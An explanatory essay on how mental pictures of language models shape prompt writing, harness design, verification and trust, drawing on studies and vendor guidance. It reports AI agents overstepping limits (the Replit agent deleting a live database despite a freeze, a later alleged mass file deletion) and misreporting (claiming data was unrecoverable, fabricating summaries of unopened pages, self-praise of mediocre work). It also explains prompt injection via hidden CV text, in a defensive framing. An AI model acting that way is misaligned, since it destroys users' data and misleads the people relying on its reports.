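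Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version of this habit in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers ran each prompt 100 times on every question, at temperature zero.

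Across all the questions, the choice between a polite prompt and an order made no significant difference for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, one of three comparisons did show a difference. With the polite prompt, the share of questions it answered correctly in most attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher. On single questions, however, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other, for no evident reason. Someone who tried both prompts on one question could conclude that orders work, while someone who tried another question could conclude that they backfire. Either belief could lead to a habit that lowers accuracy on some questions, whereas pressing CLEAR several times on Norman's calculators did no harm.

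This experiment tested an order rather than a threat, so it doesn't settle whether LivePerson's phrases work. It also used 2024 models that write no reasoning trace. But it gives a good reason to distrust advice that rests on a few striking examples.

Specifying the format of the answer in the prompt had a clearer effect. It raised the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries by 8.6 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o-mini by 12.1 points. The share that the models got right on most tries hardly changed. So the instruction made the answers more consistent without making the models noticeably better at science, which is what an engineer with the function picture would hope for.

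Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the models of 2022, but reasoning models write out the steps without being asked. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI advised developers at o1's release to keep prompts simple and direct, and warned that extra guidance and examples might make results worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro" mode, a setting that makes the model do more work on each request, and says there is no need to ask it to "think harder".

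The old request may still help when a developer turns reasoning off. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* describes a mode without reasoning tokens, in which OpenAI says a suitable prompt could still produce more careful work. On other models the request can do harm. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to write out its internal reasoning in the response can trigger a refusal, after which the product may fall back on an older model. An engineer who copied "explain your reasoning in full" from an old prompt could then be paying for the new model but often getting answers from the older one.

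### What the makers of models recommend

Anthropic's guides increasingly describe Claude as a capable coworker. In 2024, *Be clear & direct* already suggested trying a prompt on a colleague, but it called Claude "a powerful tool". The current guide compares Claude to a brilliant new employee. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, written for office users, compares it to "a highly capable colleague" with whom the user agrees on the result and whose steps need less checking.

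The new employee is the more useful comparison for someone writing a prompt because it shows what the model lacks. Anthropic gives the example of a product that reads responses aloud. Telling the model not to use ellipses works better if the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine can't pronounce them. The model can then also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model has to guess what the user wants whenever the prompt leaves something open, and that longer tasks involve more guesses.

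One OpenAI guide compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker, who needs only a goal, and a GPT model to a junior co-worker, who needs explicit instructions. This comparison helps a developer decide how much detail to write. The guide also compares the developer's message to a function definition and the user's message to the function's arguments, which helps the developer decide what to put in each message. For example, the refund rules go in the developer's message, and each customer's email goes in the user's message.

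Recent guides ask for less detail than older ones did:

| Subject | Earlier practice | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning the answer for the model to continue | Developers used it to force a format or skip an introduction | Anthropic: Claude models since version 4.6 reject it; give a direct instruction or a schema |
| Emphasis | "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Anthropic: "Use this tool when..." |
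| Planning | A sample prompt for GPT-5.1 demanded extensive planning before each function call | OpenAI: describe the result and let GPT-5.5 choose the route |
| Comments in code | Claude Code's prompt told the model to write none by default | Anthropic: tell the model to match the surrounding code |

The first change removes from Anthropic's products the technique that most clearly treats the model as a pattern matcher, writing the start of a text for it to complete. Google's *Prompt design strategies* still shows developers how to do this with Gemini.

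The companies offer some evidence for shorter prompts. Anthropic removed over 80% of the instructions that Claude Code gives its newest models and saw no measurable loss on its coding tests. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. Both companies ran their own tests, and only on coding, and OpenAI tells developers to treat its figures as directional. OpenAI's method is more widely useful than its figures. A developer starts with a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions or examples, reruns the same tests and repeats the process.

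A shorter prompt isn't always better, because a capable model also responds more strongly to the instructions that remain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can read, and that unclear or conflicting instructions may make it stop work early. The model is also more likely to ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption, so the guide supplies new paragraphs for developers who want it to continue without asking. An engineer who moves from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 may have to delete some old instructions and add others. Absolute rules are still useful for things that must never happen, though a prompt can't enforce them.

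### How people write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, examined how people without AI expertise design prompts. Participants expected the model to understand a plain description of what they wanted, and when it failed, they blamed the model's limits rather than the prompt. Drawing on this research, *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) adds that people's improvements didn't accumulate because they judged prompts by isolated results. Plain descriptions work much better now, but judging prompts by isolated results is still just as unreliable.

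Programmers also misjudge what tools and memory the model has. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 and could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. A model flagged 754 conversations, and people who checked them found that 450 (about 4% of the total) contained a request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. For example, some users pasted a web address and asked for information from the page. The true share may be higher, since the screening could have missed cases, or lower, since some users may have been testing the assistant.

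The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. Sometimes it made up a result, and among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where a result was easiest to make up. A user who pastes a link and gets a plausible summary has no reason to suspect that the assistant never opened the page. Picturing the model as a colleague encourages this mistake, because any colleague can open a link. Many current assistants can too, so the same request may now be sensible. To tell whether it is, the user needs to know about the harness, which a picture of the model alone doesn't cover.

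Experienced users can make the opposite mistake and expect too little. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The briefs for people gave a direction and left room to explore, like a compass, while the briefs for AI were like railway tracks, with step-by-step instructions, background material and required check-ins. One participant expected an AI system to "steamroll right ahead" unless the brief made it stop.

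These professionals pictured AI as a literal-minded executor, although the companies' guides now recommend prompts that give general direction more than detailed steps. The participants may have had good reasons, since they drew on long experience with agents. But nobody ran the briefs, so the study can't show which kind produces better work. Anthropic says that detailed instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. If that holds more widely, some careful users are writing instructions suited to a model they no longer use. The participants wanted AI to question unclear goals as a good colleague would, but they didn't want to treat it exactly like a person, and were glad that they didn't have to motivate it.

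Practice alone doesn't seem to correct a wrong picture of the model. Dingler cites an interview study by Liang and others of 20 professional developers, in which even people who had written dozens of prompts did not form reliable mental models of how a model would respond. In a later study, Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, observed eight and surveyed 50 to find out what developers need to know when they change a prompt inside software. They listed 50 needs and compared them with 72 tools. No tool addressed 16 of the needs, including four of the most important, and developers met most of the others by hand even where tools existed.

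Dingler concludes that developers should treat prompts as software, with a specification, a version history and tests. The argument is sound for any prompt that runs without a person reading each result. Dingler acknowledges that this approach costs money. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to rerun, but each test of a prompt requires paid calls to a model, so teams are tempted to try a few inputs and stop.

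### Choosing between two prompts

Suppose the shop tests two prompts on 200 emails that staff have already labelled. Prompt A, the specification, classifies 176 correctly (88%), and prompt B, the briefing, classifies 184 (92%). B looks better, but another 200 emails might have given a different result. If the engineer had tested each prompt on its own random sample of 200 emails, the standard error of the difference would be

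SE = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 0.030

or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −2 to +10 points. The data would be compatible with B being much better, and also with B being slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points in this way, the engineer would need nearly 900 emails for each prompt.

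The engineer can do better by running both prompts on the same emails and comparing them case by case. Emails that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't help to choose between them. Only the disagreements do, and the same totals can hide very different numbers of them:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts right | 174 | 164 |
| Only B right | 10 | 20 |
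| Only A right | 2 | 12 |
| Both prompts wrong | 14 | 4 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if neither prompt is better | 3.9% | 22% |

In both columns A gets 176 right and B gets 184. If neither prompt were better, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss between A and B. Twelve tosses can fall in 2^12, or 4,096, ways. A wins at most two tosses in 79 of these, and B does in another 79, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as the first column's 10 to 2 is 158/4,096, or 3.9%. This calculation is an exact McNemar test. In the first column the engineer has fairly good evidence that B is better. In the second, a 20 to 12 split is unremarkable for 32 tosses, so the gap may well be noise.

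Randomness in the model's output adds to the uncertainty, because a prompt that scores higher on an email today may score lower on it tomorrow. The engineer can run each prompt several times on every email and compare the average scores, as Meincke and colleagues did with their 100 runs. Five runs on 200 emails give a better estimate for those 200 but, unlike 1,000 different emails, add no information about other customers.

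The engineer also has to test a prompt on different emails from the ones used to choose it. Dingler compares reusing the same emails to overfitting, where a trained model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 93% on 200 emails by luck alone. The shop should therefore develop its prompts on one set of emails and compare the finalists on an unused set.

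The shop may prefer A even if B's gain of 4 points is real, for example if B would have wrongly paid out several hundred pounds on the two emails that only A got right. If the test is inconclusive, the cheaper prompt is a sensible choice.

The result applies only to the model that produced it. Dingler cites a study that gave the same task to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and found that the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. OpenAI recommends that developers tie a product to a dated version of a model and keep a set of tests to run before switching versions. The shop can rerun both prompts on its 200 emails before each switch, since a briefing that did worse than a specification on one model may do better on the next.

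## How the picture of the model shapes system architecture

A system's architecture is the division of work between the model, ordinary code and people. An engineer can change a prompt in minutes, but changing the architecture takes much longer, so a wrong picture of the model does more lasting damage there. The engineer has to decide what to delegate to the model, how finely to split the work and what to check, and the four pictures suggest different answers.

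| Picture | What to delegate | How finely to split the work | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Producing candidate answers | Into pieces that resemble familiar tasks | Every candidate, using something other than a language model |
| Function | Only the judgments that ordinary code can't make | Into single decisions with a fixed form of answer | The form of each output, and the error rate on labelled cases |
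| Colleague | A goal, with tools and a free choice of steps | As little as possible | The finished work |
| Role-player | A job with a title, such as programmer or tester | By job, with one agent for each | One agent's work, using another agent in a reviewing role |

### Leaving the facts to ordinary code

Microsoft's prototype for summarising industrial shift logs shows what can go wrong when a model does work that needs no judgment. The summary tells the next crew what happened and what remains to be done, and also feeds a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The prototype put the whole log into one prompt and asked for the whole summary. The output was well formed, but required sections were always missing or empty. A crew that saw an empty list of pending tasks might conclude that there were none.

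The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For over half the fields, it did. Timestamps, entry numbers, severity ratings and operators' descriptions only need copying. Interpretation is necessary to decide whether a problem was still active, or to turn a handover note into a list of tasks. This exercise took a few hours and led to a system with four passes:

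1. Ordinary code copies the values that exist in the log and puts the events in order.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation. Each answer carries the number of the entry it concerns.
3. Ordinary code merges the two. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.
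4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries that support it.

This design follows the function picture, since the model answers narrow questions and never writes the document. It raised compliance with the schema from 0% to 47%, or seven of the 15 synthetic logs in the test. In all eight failures, the operator had recorded no system conditions, so the code left some sections empty and a reader couldn't tell a quiet shift from a software fault. The engineers made the system write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Fixes of this kind raised compliance to 73% and then to 100%.

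The gains after 47% came from handling empty inputs, not from better judgment by the model. Compliance also means only that the sections have content, so a fully compliant summary could still put a serious fault in the wrong section. And with only 15 logs, a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, even if the logs had been a random sample of real ones.

The result for the copied fields is stronger because it doesn't depend on the sample. The model never writes the timestamps, so it can't get them wrong. The shop could do the same for refunds by taking the order number, price and delivery date from its database and asking the model only what the customer wants.

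### Pairing a generator with a verifier

If a language model is a pattern matcher, it makes sense to let it guess freely and have something else decide which guesses are right. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design of this kind in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The design reflects Kambhampati's view that models perform approximate retrieval.

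In Blocks World, for example, the model proposes a list of moves for rearranging stacks of blocks. A program that encodes the rules checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the program returns feedback, which can range from "try again" to a list of every error, and the model proposes another plan. Other programs can check a budget or a timetable. A language model may evaluate style, since nobody can define correct style exactly.

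The design depends on a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong plan, so a wrong guess wastes time but does no other harm. In tests that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average without help. With a verifier in the loop, success reached 82% in Blocks World within 15 rounds and 70% in a logistics problem. When the researchers disguised Blocks World by renaming its actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan and the verifier can't supply one.

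GPT-4 could not replace the verifier. The researchers asked it to colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours, and then to criticise its own solutions. The self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 passed over correct colourings it had already found. Kambhampati and colleagues also avoid having people prompt the model and check its plans in each round. This would take too much of those people's time, and someone who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the answer, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did.

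The design has held up better than the claim in the paper's title, which rests on models from 2024 and earlier. Coding agents that run tests after each change use the same design, though a test suite isn't strictly sound, since wrong code can pass it. AlphaProof Nexus also uses it, with a proof checker. A stronger model needs fewer rounds, and the verifier still catches its rarer mistakes, so an engineer who believes that models reason can use this design too.

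Its main limit is that somebody has to write the rules. The shop can easily verify that an order exists and that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid, but no program of that kind can verify that "I don't want a third" is a request for money.

### Voting

When no verifier exists, a system can ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This treats errors as random noise, as the function picture does. If a model is right 80% of the time on every case and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right with probability

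Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(5−k) ≈ 0.94

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the five votes are right.

Suppose instead that the model always fails on a tenth of the cases. To average 80% overall, it must be right about 89% of the time on the others. Voting raises that 89% to about 99% but doesn't help the cases that always fail, so the total is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If the model always failed on a fifth of the cases and always succeeded on the rest, voting would add nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were mostly repeatable like this. Before using five votes, an engineer should therefore run some labelled cases several times and check whether the same ones fail each time.

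Voting works best on small steps, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* demonstrates with MAKER, the system from the company Cognizant that completed the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi. For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

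1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, each move has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Because no call included the whole history, the context couldn't fill with old text. Small steps also make it easy to compare answers, since two calls are far more likely to return the same single move than the same long series of moves.

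MAKER discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning traces, because they estimated it would reach the required reliability more cheaply than OpenAI's reasoning models.

The errors weren't fully independent. When the researchers accepted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. The prompt also contained the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle.

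The paper advises engineers to give agents tiny tasks instead of human-level roles. This is sensible for work with many similar steps, such as reading the totals from a million invoices. It helps less when the hard part is deciding what the steps should be.

### Agents with job titles

Other engineers give agents human roles. In ChatDev, a system for writing software, agents play a CEO, a CTO, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and pass messages to one another. This design combines the role-player picture with the colleague picture, because it assumes that a division of labour that suits people will also suit models.

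The advantage of agent teams over single agents has shrunk as models have improved. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, reran a comparison in which a team had originally beaten a single agent by 16.0 percentage points on a set of short programming problems. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team's advantage was 1.2 points. Across the tasks they studied, teams typically read at least four times as many input tokens as a single agent, and in one case 220 times as many. In some failures, the analyst and tester agents raised so many unnecessary special cases that the coding agent wrote an incorrect program. Teams kept an advantage on very hard competition mathematics.

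The structure of the task seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams did best on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, where one scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. They did worst on planning where each step depends on the last, where one scored 70.0% lower. Agents that worked separately, with no check on their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the results.

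Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so this threshold is a rough guide, but it does suggest trying one agent first. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written instructions was about as accurate as a team of agents on three older benchmarks and used 54% fewer tokens.

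### A goal, tools and an evaluator

An engineer who pictures the model as a colleague gives an agent a goal and some tools and lets it choose the steps. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much structure such an agent needs. One of its engineers wanted Claude to build complete applications from a request of one to four sentences. In earlier attempts, models had lost coherence on long tasks as the context filled, and some had wrapped up early as they approached what they took to be the context limit. Models had also praised their own work when it was plainly mediocre.

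The engineer's harness divided the work among three agents:

- The planner turned the request into a full product specification. It left out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built afterwards.
- The generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed criticism.

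Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one sprint had 27 criteria.

Using Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer asked both a single agent and the harness to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The harness's program had more features and produced a working game, though a wall too high to jump over blocked one level. The harness run cost over 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The comparison also doesn't show whether 20 attempts by the single agent, for about the same money, would have included a working game.

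In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults and then approved the application anyway. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, found the judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. Even so, making a separate evaluator strict was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic cut made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time.

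| Part of the harness | Why it was there | What the engineer did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which restarted the agent with an empty context and handover notes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context filled | Dropped them with Opus 4.5, which largely lacked this fault |
| Sprints | Earlier models needed the work in small pieces | Dropped them with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without them |
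| Planner | Without a plan, the generator built too little | Kept it |
| Evaluator | The generator left features unfinished | Kept it, but moved it to the end of the build |

The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button captured no sound. The evaluator couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

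With Opus 4.6, the evaluator still found important gaps in work at the edge of the model's ability, but on easier work it only added overhead. An engineer therefore can't decide once and for all whether a system needs an evaluator.

### Scaffolding that models outgrow

Anthropic drew from this work the general principle that each component of a harness reflects an assumption that the model can't do something by itself. The assumption may be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a new model replaces the old one. An architecture can therefore still reflect its designer's picture of the model after the model has changed.

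Outdated scaffolding can make results worse as well as waste money. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the example of harnesses that put the full output of every tool into the model's context. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter these outputs first, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Engineers who assumed that a model couldn't manage its own context would have had no reason to try this.

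Removing one part at a time can mislead engineers when parts interact. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports such tests on two small models. For the larger one, removing any of several controls made no measurable difference. A ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs improved the score together, but the ledger had no measurable benefit without the lessons. For the smaller model, removing a final gate did no harm on the tasks used during development, but on new tasks the share on which the agent delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. Engineers should repeat these tests on tasks they didn't use to design the harness.

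*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks will tend to become unnecessary as models improve, because they make up for a model's weaknesses. It predicts that separate roles and limits on each agent's context will last, because they give the work a structure whose value doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance. For example, Anthropic's sprints seemed to be part of the structure, but Opus 4.6 worked without them.

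Harnesses still matter. In *Harness^2* (2026), a better harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. But models can perform very differently in the same harness. In *RIFT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild simulated worlds in code, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.12 and three other models scored between 17.97 and 43.82, all in Claude Code. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) argues that harnesses "don't shrink, they move", because better models make harder tasks feasible and those tasks need their own support.

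### Instructions that nothing enforces

Engineers also make the opposite mistake and leave out a control because they have told the model what not to do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

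Nothing outside the prompt enforced the warnings. Replit used one database for both development and live data at the time, the agent had direct access to it, and SaaStr found that the platform offered no way to enforce a freeze. An employee who ignored eleven warnings might lose their job, which is one reason people can usually rely on instructions to colleagues. An instruction to a model makes some outputs less likely but doesn't make any action impossible.

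The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of what went wrong because models' accounts of how they reached an output are often wrong.

Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, development changes don't directly modify live data. A similar mistake during development would now destroy test records rather than live data. Such mistakes have continued elsewhere. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code in September 2026.

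Instructions are weaker still when a model reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model has to process. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the model to recommend an interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

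The developer's instructions and a stranger's text reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and only the network's learned behaviour can keep them apart. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks engineers may never eliminate the problem. He attributes it to next-token prediction, but the shared sequence is enough to support his conclusion. A next-token predictor can still learn to tell an instruction from a quotation, and training does make attacks harder.

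He advises limiting what the system can do, using controls that don't depend on a language model. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The shop's customers can't issue refunds, so the model that reads their emails shouldn't be able to either. It can return a classification, and separate code can check the order, cap the amount and refer larger refunds to an employee.

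The same reasoning applies to an agent's credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps access tokens outside the environment where Claude's code runs. Giving the agent a token with narrow permissions would have been easier, but that is safe only if the model can't find a harmful use for the token, and a more capable model might find one. Engineers should therefore keep the controls that limit damage, even when they remove scaffolding that a better model no longer needs.

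Osmani recommends hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points and can block a command before it executes. He would add a constraint only after a real failure. That is reasonable for coding style, where a mistake does little harm, but an engineer working with a live database needs the constraint before the first failure.

### When a check is worth its cost

For mistakes with a known and limited cost, an engineer can calculate whether a check is worthwhile. It pays when

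error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

The detection rate is the share of errors that the check catches, and the loss is what each uncaught error costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50, and a second model catches 80% of wrong refunds at $0.10 per email. If the first model is wrong on 2% of emails, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $50, or $0.80 per email, which is clearly worth the $0.10. If the first model is wrong on 0.1%, the check saves $0.04 per email, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of 0.25%.

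So a better model can make a check wasteful even though the check works as well as before. This happened with Anthropic's evaluator on easier tasks. How much each mistake costs matters just as much. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same check would save $4 per case if each mistake cost $5,000.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check also stops 5% of correct decisions, and each takes $3 of an employee's time to clear, the check costs about $0.25 per email instead of $0.10, and the break-even error rate rises to about 0.6%. The detection rate can also be lower than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The shop can measure the rate by planting known errors and counting how many the check finds.

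Measuring a low error rate takes a lot of data. If the model makes no mistakes on 200 labelled emails, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 emails without a mistake. Until the shop has tested a new model that thoroughly, keeping the check is safer, and it costs only $100 per 1,000 emails.

An average error rate is a poor guide when somebody can profit from the errors. A customer who finds a wording that triggers an undeserved refund can use it again and tell others, so an error that was rare in testing may become common in use. A cap on automatic refunds limits the loss from each attempt, whatever the wording.

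## How the picture of the model shapes trust and review

Once a system is running, somebody has to decide how much of its output to check. An engineer who thinks of the model as a colleague may check too little, while one who thinks of it as a pattern matcher may check too much. Both mistakes cost money. People are also bad at judging from their own experience how much a model helps them.

### Calibrated trust

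Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its success rate on the task justifies. Suppose the shop's model classifies 95% of refund emails correctly. An employee who expects about 95% has calibrated trust, one who expects 99.9% trusts it too much, and one who expects 70% trusts it too little. An employee may judge the model's accuracy on emails correctly but be far too confident in it on photographs of cracked lids. How much to rely on the model also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so 95% may be enough for sorting emails but not for paying refunds.

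People can like and use a tool without trusting it. Ferino, Hoda and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Tightrope of LLMs for Software Development*, interviewed 22 software practitioners. Fourteen disagreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", yet more than half sent a model at least six prompts a day. Using a model this often without trusting it is sensible if they check the results.

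Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show a similar split. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025 more respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%), and that 66% complained of answers that were almost right. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% had a favourable view of AI tools. Asked how much they trusted the output, they answered:

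| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concludes that over 87% of respondents now have some trust in the output, compared with 31% a year earlier. That comparison is misleading because the 87% includes everyone who trusts output they can easily verify. Someone who relies entirely on the check and doesn't trust the model could give that answer. Our World in Data also points out that respondents choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers.

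The tasks developers delegate to AI may be better evidence of their trust than the feelings they report. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This fits the greater harm that mistakes can do in live systems. The survey didn't measure how often the tools were right, so it doesn't show that developers' trust is calibrated.

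### Tool or teammate

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has studied how developers' descriptions of AI relate to what they expect of it. In *AI in Software Engineering*, Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025) went back to 38 interviews from spring 2024 in which programmers had defined AI in their own words. About 80% described AI as a machine, software or a tool, with some comparing it to a search engine and others calling it a pattern recogniser. The other 20% used human terms such as "colleague" or "companion". Less experienced programmers tended to describe AI as a teacher or expert, while experienced ones often described it as an intern or junior engineer whose work needs review.

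Developers who saw AI as a tool set stricter standards for accuracy, code style and up-to-date information, and were more likely to stop using it if it fell short. Those who saw it as a teammate also had technical standards, but they valued its speed and its help with tedious work. They tolerated its limitations much as they would a colleague's.

In January 2025, 102 people from JetBrains' list of research volunteers completed a survey. They picked the roles that AI tools play from a list of 13, and rated the tools' usefulness and ease of use. Seventy picked "assistant" and 69 picked "tool", so at least 37 picked both. In the interviews, "assistant" had counted as a human term, so the overlap suggests that people distinguish tools from teammates less sharply than the 80/20 split implies.

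People who picked more roles rated AI tools as more useful (a correlation of 0.59) and easier to use (0.56), and had tried more of them (0.28). Coding experience did not correlate significantly with any of these.

Zakharov and colleagues suggest that mental models directly influence AI adoption, but correlations can't establish this. Developers who already find AI useful may discover more roles for it, or enthusiasts may tick more boxes and give higher ratings. Ratings for usefulness and ease of use correlated at 0.94, so they may largely reflect one general attitude. The samples are also small. A measured correlation of 0.28 among 102 people is compatible with a true one from about 0.09 to 0.45, and 20% of the interviews is about eight people. The study also didn't measure how well the tools performed, so it can't show whether the strict developers or the tolerant ones had the more accurate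 view.

### Changing the description but not the system

The way a system is described can affect how much people trust it. In a 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, summarised by Zakharov and colleagues, people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that its motives were caring, manipulative or neutral. Those who read that it was caring rated it highest for trustworthiness, empathy and performance. The conversations then reinforced the belief, plausibly because users who expect kindness write warmly, and a model continuing a warm conversation usually replies warmly.

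Another experiment varied how independently an AI system seemed to act and whether it used subjective language. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy when it seemed to act independently, and as more trustworthy and more likeable when it used subjective language. Ratings were highest when it did both, though the effects depended on how much participants knew about AI.

In both experiments, trust rose for reasons other than better answers. A company that gives its assistant a warm personality may therefore make its customers' trust less accurate, unless they trusted it too little before. Zakharov and colleagues suggest that presenting a coding assistant as a junior developer would encourage oversight, and that presenting it as an expert could lead to over-reliance. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

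### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

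Their measure of discrimination, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

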